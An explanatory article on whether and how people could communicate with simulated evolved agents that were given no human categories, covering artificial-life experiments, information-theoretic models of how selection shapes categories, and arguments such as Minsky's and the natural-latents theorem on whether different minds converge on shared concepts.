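# Communicating with evolved agents that were given no human concepts

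## What an evolved agent without a given ontology is

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media. Researchers build simulated worlds in which small programs feed, reproduce and die, and over many generations mutation and selection can turn these programs into competent foragers or hunters. Nobody gives the programs human text, labelled pictures or a list of the kinds of thing their world contains. They come to draw certain distinctions because doing so helped their ancestors leave offspring. The numbers inside an agent's network may therefore not correspond to the words people use for things, which makes it hard to ask the agent anything.

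### The basic terms

An agent is anything that takes readings from an environment and acts on that environment. Its controller is the network or program that turns the readings into actions. In an evolved agent, repeated mutation and selection produced the controller, and no engineer wrote its rules.

In philosophy, "ontology" refers to the nature of beings and the categories they fall into, but computer scientists use the word more narrowly. *Representation Learning for Weakly Supervised Relation Extraction* (2021) cites Tom Gruber's 1993 definition, "a specification of a conceptualization", and explains it as the entities in some domain, the classes they belong to and the relations among them. A database that files Bill Gates under the class Person has such an ontology because its builders provided the class. A wider sense is more useful for agents. In this sense, an agent's ontology is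 the kinds of things, properties and relations it uses to represent its world, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

A concept is an internal distinction that an agent uses in the same way across many situations. For example, an agent has a concept of water if one internal state of its network correlates with nearby water and affects what the agent does when it is thirsty, when it flees and when it reproduces. An agent that responds to water in those three situations through three unrelated sets of connections has no such concept, even if an observer could not tell the two agents apart.

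Grounding is the link between a signal or internal state and the things in the world it is about. If a value inside the network rises whenever the agent stands on food, it may equally be grounded in food or in something that always lies next to food.

Fitness is how many offspring a controller leaves. Virtually every evolutionary algorithm has a fitness function that scores candidates and guides selection, according to *Genesis* (2026), whereas biological evolution has none. The experiments in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) use a fitness function. Each network goes through 20 randomised trials, f is the share of a trial that it survives, and its score is F = 0.9 × min(f) + 0.1 × mean(f). The score depends mostly on the worst trial, so a network that does well in 19 trials but dies early in one ranks low. Each run breeds from the best scorers for 150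 generations, and about 5% of more than 2,000 runs produced a network with a perfect score.

The other option is to have no score. Agents that find food live long enough to copy themselves, the others die first, and this alone determines which controllers spread. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) write in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the only goals in such worlds are to survive and replicate. They add that although survival and reproduction drive the search, an agent that learns may itself pursue something else that only correlated with them, as human hunger correlated with getting enough energy.

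### One run, step by step

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent large example, in which the agents have no reward signal or stated objective.

A run begins with agents controlled by neural networks whose connection weights are random, and these first agents behave more or less aimlessly. The largest worlds start with 32,768 agents on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Each of these agents has a small network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters.

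At every time step, each agent's network converts its sensor readings into a probability for each available action, and the simulator draws one action according to those probabilities. An agent can rest, turn either way, step forward, eat one of three resources (water, energy or biomass) or reproduce. In some runs it can also attack. Every action uses a little energy and water, and an agent that uses too much of either quickly loses health. Agents also lose health as they age. When an agent dies, whatever it was carrying drops onto the cell where it stood.

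Biomass is the material of bodies, and an agent must collect a surplus of it before it can reproduce. When it does, a child appears in the cell behind it. The child's network is a copy of the parent's with small random changes to the weights, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. Nothing else ever changes a network, as Aaron Walsman, who led the study, stressed to John (2026) in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, an account for the Harvard institute where the team works. Populations failed to develop new behaviour and died out when the changes were a tenth as large, and they also collapsed when the changes were ten times as large.

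The cycle then repeats for two million time steps, or until nobody is left. The largest population passed 60,000.

The researchers varied the sensors and the size of the world. Every agent could sense its age, health and stores, and the resources in its cell. Some also had a compass, which gave the direction they were facing, and some could see a patch of 7 by 7 cells around them.

In the world called Beach, which has both sea and dry land, agents need water from the sea, and biomass piles up ashore. One run without a compass shows how it got there. Agents in the sea multiplied, blundered onto land, failed to find the way back and died, and each death moved some biomass out of the water. The sea could feed fewer and fewer of them, and the last agent died at around step 185,000. In a matching run with a compass some agents began at around step 150,000 to walk inland, eat and return. Bejjani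 and colleagues call this mining and count it as having happened when the free biomass on land falls at least 10% from its peak. They ran each condition four times:

| World size | Starting agents | Mining, compass | Extinct, compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
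| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs per condition is few, so the team did 192 more at two of the world sizes. Populations in the 128-cell world died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the 512-cell world. Having a compass cut the extinction rate by about 97% and raised the rate at which mining appeared by a factor of about 35, though with a wide uncertainty range (14 to 89).

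The researchers divided the same total area and number of starting agents among 4 large worlds, 16 medium ones or 64 small ones. Mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations collapsed. This suggests that a large world's advantage is not just that it offers more chances for a lucky mutation. Walsman's explanation is that a large population can survive an early disaster, which gives a useful behaviour time to establish itself.

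In an all-water world where agents could attack, sighted populations on the 512-cell grid averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for blind ones. Sighted agents spent less of their time moving (26% against 42%) and more eating (53% against 40%). They attacked a third as often but made about twice as many kills per attack. The researchers take this as a sign of specialised predation but warn of confounding factors, since blind agents sometimes bunched up, and in a crowd almost any attack hits another agent.

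All of these measurements are of behaviour, so they don't show whether anything inside the networks represents the sea. A compass agent's network has no memory, so each step depends only on the current readings. An agent that comes home from the beach could look as if it knows where the sea is by following a rule as short as "when water runs low, turn until the compass reads west, then walk", if the sea lay to the west. The results on other terrains fit this explanation. Compass agents mined in every run on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always ends in water, but in only two of four runs around a lake and three of four along a channel, where no rule that simple works. Bejjani and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

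### Two readings of "ontology-free"

"Ontology-free agent" is not an established term, and it can mean two things. It can mean that the designers supplied no categories, labels or human text, which anyone can check against the design of the experiment. It can also mean that the agent has no separable categories, so that nothing inside it functions as a concept. The second does not follow from the first, because selection might produce either a compact internal state for water or a tangle of processes that keeps the agent alive without one.

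The absence of symbols does not settle whether an evolved agent has concepts, because a network can sort its inputs consistently without symbols. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, work with evolved grazing agents whose networks have 300 weights. They call such networks "generally opaque to a human observer" and point out that evolution in their world involves no symbolic representations. It is also easy to credit an agent with concepts it lacks. One simple policy they write out compares the grass readings for the agent's own cell and the four directions around it, then moves the agent toward the largest. An agent running that formula would look like an animal searching for pasture, but it would only be comparing five numbers, with no concept of pasture.

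For these reasons, it is safest to use the term to mean only that no one gave the agent categories. The agent may or may not have formed some of its own.

### What the designers still choose

The claim that an evolved agent was given no human concepts needs qualifying. Its designers decide what it can sense, what it can do and how its world works, and each decision favours some distinctions over others.

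Bejjani and colleagues gave their agents a separate eating action for each resource, so the distinction between water, energy and biomass was built into the world before any agent evolved. They also gave each agent a colour that mutates across generations, which in theory lets sighted agents tell one sort of agent from another. They set the force of an attack too, and when they halved it, agents attacked much less. So whether "prey" was a distinction worth drawing depended partly on a value the researchers chose.

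In Wang and colleagues' grazing world, each agent's network receives eleven inputs: grass in four directions and underfoot, the presence of other agents in four directions, and the agent's own energy and age. These inputs don't distinguish relatives from strangers, so selection could not lead the networks to treat kin differently on sight. The agents had no fitness function, but Wang and colleagues found the map and its settings with a separate evolutionary search, whose fitness function favoured worlds with many long-lived agents.

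The structure of an agent's network can also give it categories. In *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), agents evolved by survival alone in a world that also contains programmable robots. Each agent's network has separate input modules for terrain, other agents and robots, so the agents never had to discover that robots and agents are different kinds of thing.

The designers know what each sensor measures and what each action does, which gives anyone trying to communicate with the agent some basis for guessing at the rest. But they do not know how the network combines the sensor readings to produce an action.

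### The contrast with a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns human categories from the vast amounts of human writing it is trained on, unlike an evolved agent that was given no human concepts. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that models trained this way capture even human notions of what is interesting.

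The difference persists when a language model is put into a simulated survival world. In the simulations of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), the agents are language models that gather resources, fight and reproduce, with no behavioural instructions, worked examples or extra training. When only some of the agents could reproduce and they had to compete for mates, attacks stopped entirely. The paper compares the training data to a "genetic memory" holding millennia of human strategic knowledge. An observer who explains the peace by courtship is using an idea that is also common in the text the model learned from. Bejjani and colleagues' sighted agents learned from no such text, so an observer who calls them predators is applying a purely human concept, even if it may fit what they do.

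People can also ask a language model a question and get an answer in English, though the answer may be a poor guide to what goes on inside the model. They have no channel for asking a Beach agent the same question.

### Clune's worry and his reply

The computer scientist Jeff Clune considered where such methods could lead if they ever produced something far more capable. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn a network's design, how it learns and the environments it learns in, until general intelligence emerged. Clune insists that this is not an "evolutionary approach", since other search methods could drive it, so his worry about where it could lead covers more than evolved agents. But he uses Darwinian evolution as proof that the approach can work. He also concedes that his algorithms would still start from building blocks that people had chosen.

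He raises the worry when he asks how to keep self-generated environments relevant to people. He grants that a critic could object that the outcome might be an alien kind of mind "that we cannot communicate with". He replies in one sentence that if the intelligence is truly general, it and its makers could presumably learn to communicate, through effort on both sides. He adds that alien minds would be fascinating anyway, because they would teach us about the range of possible intelligences. Elsewhere he suggests using human data when generating the environments, partly to make communication easier.

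The reply is plausible, but it depends mostly on the words "truly general". It assumes an agent that can learn new things during its life, and the agents in the Beach world cannot. Their weights never change after birth and they have no memory, so they could not retain anything they were taught. The agents of Lu and colleagues are a little closer, though still far from being able to learn a language. Their weights are also fixed during life, but their networks carry a memory from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions at different times.

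An agent that could learn would also need a reason to. Clune relies on its "learning efforts" but does not say what would motivate them. In a world where only survival and reproduction matter, the agent would be rewarded for trying to understand people only if they controlled something it needed. The agent and people would also need a channel that both could use and some part of the world that both could observe, because otherwise nothing would determine what a signal referred to. Clune expects a general intelligence raised in simulation to learn quickly in the real world, which would provide the shared surroundings.

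People may also be unable to understand such agents. Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system relative to an observer, who must find its products both novel and learnable. They give the example of a mouse looking at a series of aircraft designs, which may be new to the mouse but rest on principles it cannot grasp. In his reply, Clune assumes that people would not be in the mouse's position.

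Clune expects his method to produce "a very large black box" that might take many years to understand. He thinks that what matters most for safety is understanding such a system around the time it becomes powerful, so it is not enough that people and the system could eventually learn to communicate. The evolved agents that exist now cannot learn to communicate with people, so the people studying them have to find out on their own what the agents distinguish.

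## How selection produces categories that differ from human ones

Selection acts on what an agent does. A mutation that lets a network tell two things apart helps only if the agent then treats them differently and leaves more offspring as a result, so it gives no advantage when the best response to both is the same. A network also has limited capacity, so a useless distinction may take up room that a useful one needs. Over many generations, selection tends to produce categories that group things by how the agent should respond to them, which is often not how people group them.

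Male Australian jewel beetles mount discarded beer bottles until heat, starvation or ants kill them, according to the column *Perception Deception*. Like female beetles, the bottles are big, brown, shiny and dimpled. The males put bottles and females in one category, although people see them as very different objects. This category worked well until people started throwing bottles away, because males gained nothing from a finer test as long as nothing else around them looked like a female.

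### A world with four objects

Suppose an agent lives among fruit, water, thorn bushes and rocks, all equally common. It gains 3 points of fitness for approaching fruit or water, loses 3 for approaching a thorn bush and loses 1 for approaching a rock. Avoiding an object has no effect on fitness. The controller has room for one bit, so it can sort the objects into two classes and attach one action to each.

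If the agent separates fruit and water from thorn bushes and rocks, it can approach the first two and avoid the others. It then earns (3 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.5 on average, the most any controller could earn here.

If the agent separates plants from non-plants, it has to treat fruit and thorn bushes alike. Approaching both gains 3 and loses 3, which is no better than avoiding both. Approaching water and rocks gains 3 and loses 1, so the best average is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. An agent that approached everything would also average (3 + 3 − 3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, so an agent with only one bit gains nothing in this world by using it to recognise plants.

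Suppose a designer uses the successful controller's classes to answer the question "is this object a plant?" Each of the two classes contains one plant and one non-plant, so knowing the object's class leaves the odds even. Rewording the question would not help, because the controller has discarded the distinction. The agent's sensors may still respond differently to fruit and water, but its behavior does not depend on that difference.

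The odds are exactly even only because the example is symmetrical. If there were no rocks, the agent would avoid only thorn bushes, and a designer who saw it avoid something would know that the thing was a plant. In less symmetrical worlds, a designer can usually infer something about a human category from an evolved class, though perhaps very little.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory provides a way to measure how little. The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks:

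H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible value, and the unit is the bit. Four equally likely objects have an entropy of 2 bits, which is the uncertainty that two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would remove. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The class "fruit or water" narrows four objects down to two, so it carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about which object is present. There is also 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the object is a plant, and knowing the class removes none of it, so the mutual information between the class and being a plant is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the world without rocks, it would be about 0.25 bits.

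The table compares several ways of grouping the four objects. A slash separates one class from the next.

| Grouping | Bits kept about the object | Best average payoff | Bits about "is it a plant?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thorn bush / the rest | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Fruit, water / thorn bush, rock | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fruit, thorn bush / water, rock | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
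| Fruit, thorn bush / water / rock | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All four apart | 2 | 1.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

A controller that keeps 1.5 bits of information can score half as much as one that keeps 1 bit, if it keeps the wrong information. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) also found that keeping more information can go with a lower score, in a similar world. They listed all 15 ways to group four equally likely states and calculated the best score each grouping allowed on three yes-or-no tasks. On one task, a grouping that kept 1 bit allowed a perfect score, while another that kept 1.5 bits allowed only 75%.

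They also compared each grouping with finer versions, which split its classes without merging any. The best possible score was higher for the finer version in 90 of 135 comparisons and equal in the other 45. So discarding a distinction never raises the best possible score. Selection favours merging classes only if keeping them separate reduces fitness or uses capacity that the agent needs elsewhere. A useless distinction can also disappear through random mutation, because selection does not preserve it.

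### What a distinction costs

In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) worked out how much information an organism should keep when memory uses resources. They start from a penalty d(x, y), the fitness an organism loses by mistaking x for y. An organism loses more by mistaking a tiger for a bush than by mistaking a bush for a tiger, and it may lose very little by mistaking a tiger for a lion. In the four-object world, an agent loses 1 by mistaking a rock for fruit, because it approaches the rock, and 3 by mistaking fruit for a rock, because it misses a meal. It loses nothing by mistaking fruit for water.

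If an organism can tolerate an average penalty of D, the least information it can get by with is

R(D) = the smallest I(class; world) for which the average penalty is at most D

Fitness then falls as the sum D + R(D)/β rises. β is larger when the organism needs fewer resources to process information. A few coarse classes are best when β is small, and finer distinctions begin to improve fitness as β grows. *The physical language of molecular codes* (2010) applies the same tradeoff between error and the resources information requires to the codes that molecules form in living cells. In that model, a code appears only once the benefit of extra information passes a critical level.

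The four-object world also has a threshold, at a penalty of 1 point per bit. If each bit subtracts p points from the agent's score, the agent scores 1.5 − p with the fruit-and-water grouping and 0.5 with no distinctions. The grouping is therefore better when p is below 1, and approaching everything is better when p is above 1. A controller that tells all four objects apart earns no more than the one-bit controller before the penalty and uses an extra bit, so it scores lower whenever p is above zero.

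Marzen and DeDeo mainly studied what happens as the world becomes more complex. They simulated environments with randomly drawn penalties and found that an organism could compress hundreds of states into a few dozen classes if it accepted an average penalty 1% as large as that from random guessing. The memory it needs can even stop growing as the number of states increases. For example, if each state can be confused with one in every hundred others at an acceptably low penalty, log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, is enough for any number of states. Memory has to keep growing with the number of states only if every confusion carries at least some minimum penalty and the organism tries to keep its average penalty below that minimum.

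Random penalties represent any particular environment poorly, but the levelling-off requires only that confusions with small penalties stay common as the world grows. Marzen and DeDeo apply the idea to predators whose prey may be toxic. They expect these predators to evolve to separate toxic from harmless prey, but to tend not to distinguish near-identical kinds within each group. The predators' categories might therefore not match the individual species that a zoologist would recognize.

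Using more information often doesn't directly reduce a simulated agent's fitness. For example, the Beach agents of Bejjani and colleagues evolve with a fixed number of network connections, so an extra distinction doesn't harm an agent unless it displaces a better one. These agents may therefore make unnecessary distinctions, and the theory predicts their classes less well than it would for an animal that has to feed its brain.

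### Does selection favour true categories?

Some researchers go much further and argue that evolution favours perceptions that do not describe the world truthfully at all. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021) prove that a strategy that maximises expected payoff does better than one that estimates the true state of the world and acts on that estimate.

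The four-object world shows how this can happen. Suppose a dim shape has a 60% chance of being a rock and a 40% chance of being water. An agent that settles on the most likely object treats the shape as a rock, avoids it and earns 0. An agent that weighs the payoffs approaches it and earns 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 on average. But an agent that tracked both probabilities and then weighed the payoffs would do equally well while representing rocks and water accurately. The example is therefore an argument against committing to a single best guess too early, which accurate representation does not require.

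*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a study of bees and bats, makes a different objection. It argues that animals can manage some tasks with shortcuts but need a true internal model of their surroundings for others, including visual perception. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, object that the environment changes. In their model, detecting apparently useless information raises an organism's fitness up to a point, even when it uses no more bits than its rival.

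If thorn bushes bore edible berries for part of the year, an agent that could tell them from rocks could start approaching them in season, whereas an agent that put both in one category would have to approach both or neither. An agent with many uses for the same objects has a similar reason to distinguish them. In the world of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, an agent can score perfectly on all three tasks only if it keeps all four states separate. People who argue that different minds end up with the same concepts also cite this pressure towards richer categories. Crude, action-based classes are therefore most likely in agents that live simple lives in stable worlds, as most existing evolved agents do.

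### Codes and concepts in populations

Payoffs do not fully determine an agent's categories. In the four-object world, the payoff is the same whether the controller marks the good class with a 1 or a 0. But agents that exchange signals need to make the same choice. In *An informational study of the evolution of codes and of emerging concepts*, Burgos and Polani (2015) modelled how a population might come to do so. They assume that organisms that are better at predicting conditions grow faster in the long run, so an agent benefits from learning from its neighbours' signals if it can interpret them.

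In the model, each agent has a sensor that reports the state of the environment almost perfectly. Its code determines the signal it gives for each sensor reading. Agents can see one another's signals but can't tell who sent them. In an example with two equally likely states, an agent's own sensor gives it 0.919 bits about the environment. If it also sees signals from two agents that share a code, the total rises to 0.979 bits. If those two agents use opposite codes, the agent learns nothing from them, because a given signal is equally likely to mean either state.

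Burgos and Polani then gave each agent four possible sensor readings and four possible signals. An optimisation program adjusted the codes until the signals of interacting agents carried as much information about one another as possible. The result depended on which agents could see which others.

When all 25 agents could see one another, they converged on a single code with a different signal for each reading. There are 24 such codes, all equally good, and which one the population ends up with depends on the starting point. Earlier in the run, 20 of the agents had agreed on a worse code that did not give every reading its own signal.

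When the agents sat on a 5 by 5 grid and saw only their neighbours, the run ended with eight different codes. The average mutual information between signals stopped rising at 1.14 bits, well below the maximum of 1.72. At least one remaining flaw could be repaired only if two or more agents changed their codes at once, because a change by one alone made things worse. In another run, the program could also change which agents interacted, and 15 agents split into two clusters with separate codes, plus two isolated agents.

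In their last experiment, Burgos and Polani built a world with nine equally likely states, drawn as a 3 by 3 square, and 20 agents of five types. Four of the types could each tell only whether the state lay in a particular block of four cells, such as the top left. The fifth type was blind and had to rely on the signals of two agents at a time. A blind agent could get at most 0.35 of a possible 3.17 bits about the state when the population had two signals available, and 1.31 bits when it had eight.

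With six or more signals available, at least one pair of signals identified the centre cell with certainty. If one signal places the state in the top-left block and another places it in the bottom-right block, the state must be the centre, the only cell the two blocks share. No single agent's sensor could pick out the centre, so the concept "centre" existed only in the combined signals, and someone who examined the sighted agents one by one would not find it.

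Burgos and Polani use "concept" more loosely than is usual here, for any signals that carry information about the environment. They also say that their program imitates only the possible outcomes of evolution, not its course, and they report individual runs as illustrations. Even with this limited realism, the grid result shows that agents with identical sensors in the same world can end up with different codes, so an observer who has learned to read one agent may misread its neighbour.

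### Unfamiliar sensors and bodies

An agent with sensors that people lack can form categories that people would not. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) notes that bees can see ultraviolet light, in which many flowers look completely different. Two flowers that look the same to a person may therefore be easy for a bee to tell apart.

Sensors alone do not produce a category, though. An agent in the four-object world whose only sensor detected plant tissue could separate plants from non-plants perfectly, but it would gain no more than an agent that approached everything. Selection would therefore not favor connecting the sensor to the agent's movements.

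In *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups*, Möller and Polani (2023) studied the effect of sensors and bodies without any payoffs. Their agent starts at a random position in an 11 by 11 area of a grid and can move one cell at a time in four directions. Its sensor points towards the neighbouring cell with the strongest scent from a source in the middle. They used a search program to find controllers whose memory, after 15 steps, held as much information as possible about the agent's starting position.

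One of the agents had only eight memory states for 121 starting cells, so it had to put many cells into the same class. Its memory held 2.906 bits about the starting position, close to the limit of 3. Möller and Polani describe the classes with names such as "north-triangle" and "northeast-diagonal". A person dividing up a square field would be unlikely to give the diagonals their own classes. The agent probably did so because two directions lead equally well towards the scent from a diagonal cell, and its sensor returns one of them at random.

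Agents with the same body did not always form the same classes either. Möller and Polani separately optimised four agents with the same sensors, movements and six memory states, and the agents divided the area differently. The researchers also rewired agents by changing which direction went with each sensor reading or movement, without changing the controllers. Some rewirings gave an agent nearly the same classes that a group of agents shared, while others did not. The same memory state in the same network can therefore stand for a different part of the world if the body changes, so interpreting that state requires studying the body as well as the network.

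### Unfamiliar physics

A simulated world need not obey the physics that people grow up with. In Möller and Polani's grid, nothing falls, breaks or blocks the view, so concepts of weight or hiding would not apply to anything. In the Beach world, a child appears in the cell behind its parent, so an agent there could benefit from a category like "good place to have behind me", which few people would think to look for.

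Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, considers the harder case of a very capable system that discovers better physics than people have. Del Rivo writes that explaining such a system's reasoning would be like a present-day physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. The essay gives two reasons to expect the system's concepts to differ from human ones: unfamiliar concepts may be more useful, and the true structure of the world may be very different from how people picture it.

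Del Rivo expects concepts such as "dog" and "table" to stay recognisable as a system improves, because once it can reliably pick out dogs or tables, there may be no better way to do so than by the features people use. Theoretical and mathematical concepts are more likely to become strange, because people keep replacing their own. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it concerns systems much more capable than any evolved agent so far. For simple evolved agents, the physics their designers chose matters more than any physics the agents might discover.

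### Categories that mix description with command

People can usually separate what a thing is ("that is water") from what to do about it ("go and drink"). A simple controller doesn't need to make this distinction. When the one-bit controller puts fruit and water in one class, its internal state could equally well mean "this is fruit or water" or "approach this", because both readings fit everything the agent does.

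The ambiguity gets worse when the right action depends on the agent's own condition. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that fitness depends on the organism, its state and the type of action as well as on the world. Suppose that approaching water still scores 3 when the agent is thirsty but −1 when it is not, and that the agent is thirsty half the time. A controller that always approaches fruit and water now averages 1.0. One that always approaches fruit but approaches water only when thirsty averages 1.125, so selection favours it.

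The controller still needs only one bit to choose between approaching and avoiding, but that bit no longer matches any class of objects. It carries about 0.02 bits of information about whether the object is water and about 0.05 bits about whether the agent is thirsty, yet it determines what the agent does. An observer who took it to mean "fruit or water here" would be wrong whenever an agent stood beside a pool but was not thirsty. Reading it as "approach" would predict every movement but would not tell the observer what the agent had found.

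## Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Evolved agents can form categories that people don't use, but several researchers argue that separately formed minds tend to converge on the same concepts. If this convergence is strong, an evolved agent probably has some familiar concepts already, and the task in communicating with it is to find out which internal state corresponds to which concept. If convergence is weak, there may be no matching state to find.

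### Minsky's argument from simple ideas

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argues that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both sides would think in similar ways. He admits that his arguments are "very weak".

One of Minsky's arguments starts from scarce resources. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. The concept of an object helps it manage space and what fills it, and the concept of a goal helps it manage its time. Minsky believes that both concepts evolve easily and have no easily evolved alternatives. He points out that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. An animal that remembered only whole scenes would never see the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. To learn, it has to pick out groups of features that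 behave predictably, which are what Minsky means by objects.

His other argument, which he calls sparseness, is that there are few simple ideas, so every search that tries simple ideas first will find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow explored this with Turing machines, which are simple model computers that read and write symbols according to a list of rules. They went through the possible machines one by one, starting with the shortest lists of rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, over and over. Minsky regards this as counting, and as the seed of arithmetic. He expects that a machine doing something similar but not identical to counting would need far more rules, so a search would find many ordinary counting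 machines first.

There are few short lists of rules, and each one has a huge number of consequences. If one consequence is changed slightly, usually no short list produces the altered version. In Minsky's example, if 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would have to equal 0 and 4 + 5 would have to equal 3, so a sum could be smaller than either of the numbers added. Mathematicians use such systems, but the systems are useless for keeping track of real things. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic itself or unthinkably complicated, and that people and aliens could therefore talk about numbers.

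The experiment is suggestive, but a machine that lengthens a string falls far short of an agent that uses numbers. The result also depends on the order of the search. Minsky and Bobrow tried simple structures first, and Minsky expects evolution to do the same. But the Beach agents of Bejjani and colleagues evolved from networks with thousands of random connection weights, where a process that takes few rules on a Turing machine may be hard to build. A Beach agent cannot count over time, because it has no memory.

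Minsky also limits his claim to creatures that can learn to solve new and hard problems. He doesn't count coral animals as intelligent, though they build on a larger scale than the pyramids, or birds that build elaborate nests, because evolution took an enormous time to find the solutions and the animals only carry them out. A Beach agent, whose weights never change after birth, is more like the coral than like Minsky's aliens. At the other extreme, he concedes that communication may be infeasible with beings that have evolved far beyond people. Even between those extremes, he writes, "at some point sparseness has to fail", because complicated things can vary in many ways.

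### Natural latents

Minsky's argument relies on the simplicity of certain ideas. The natural abstraction hypothesis relies more on the environment, holding that basic features of the world lead almost any mind to the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two minds' concepts must match.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model that assigns probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. These might come from two places or two times. Each model also contains a latent variable Λ, which the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain, without knowing which latent Bob uses, that her latent is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

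The theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions:

P[X₁, X₂ | Alice's model] = P[X₁, X₂ | Bob's model]

It also assumes that each agent's latent fully explains the connection between the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

In words, someone who already knows Λ learns nothing about one observation from the other. Given these two assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her own latent also meets a condition called redundancy:

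H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to reveal the latent. A latent that meets both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

Suppose two distant ponds are both full in the wet season and empty in the dry season, and the colour of each varies independently. If Alice's latent is the season, it is natural. She can infer the season from either pond, and once she knows it, she learns nothing more about one pond from the other. Bob's latent must also contain the season, since nothing else connects the ponds, but it may contain more. For example, it could be everything about the first pond, including its colour. Alice could then get the season from his latent by ignoring the colour.

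This example also shows why redundancy is necessary. Bob can always use either observation as his latent, because each trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice can therefore be certain of a translation only if she can work out her latent from either observation alone.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob could not recover the colour of the first pond from Alice's latent, because the season doesn't determine it. Each agent can work out the other's latent only if both latents are natural.

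In practice the conditions rarely hold exactly. Let ε₁ be the number of bits that the two observations still share once someone knows Bob's latent, and let ε₂ be the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after one observation. Then

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

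The guarantee weakens quickly as the observations become less reliable. If the seasons are equally likely and each pond is in the wrong state 1% of the time, the limit on the remaining uncertainty is about 0.16 bits. If each pond is wrong 10% of the time, the limit rises to 0.94 bits. The initial uncertainty about the season was only 1 bit, so the guarantee is almost worthless at that error rate.

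A useful natural latent exists only if the two observations share something that each reveals and are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Any sizeable portion gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed motions in well-separated portions are otherwise almost independent.

### Whether an evolved agent would meet the conditions

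The theorem as Wentworth and Lorell state it applies only to agents that assign probabilities to what they observe, which excludes many evolved agents. A Beach agent's network, for example, assigns probabilities only to its own actions. It makes no predictions about the world, so it cannot make the same predictions as a person.

The mathematics behind the theorem, however, applies to any variables that have a joint probability distribution. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss evolved agents, but a researcher could record an agent's internal state in many simulated situations and check whether that state meets the theorem's conditions.

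The one-bit controller from the four-object world approaches only fruit and water. Suppose that an object's look (X₁) and its smell (X₂) are each enough to identify it. The controller's "approach" state doesn't show whether the object is fruit or water, but the object's look and smell each do. The two observations therefore share 1 bit that the controller's state does not explain, so mediation fails.

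Translation works in the other direction. A person who knows what the object is can always work out the controller's state, and can describe the "approach" state as "fruit or water". So a person with finer categories can sometimes describe an agent's category exactly, even though the agent has no equivalent of the person's categories. But if the controller approaches water only when the agent is thirsty, the person would also have to observe the agent's thirst, because an object's look and smell don't reveal it.

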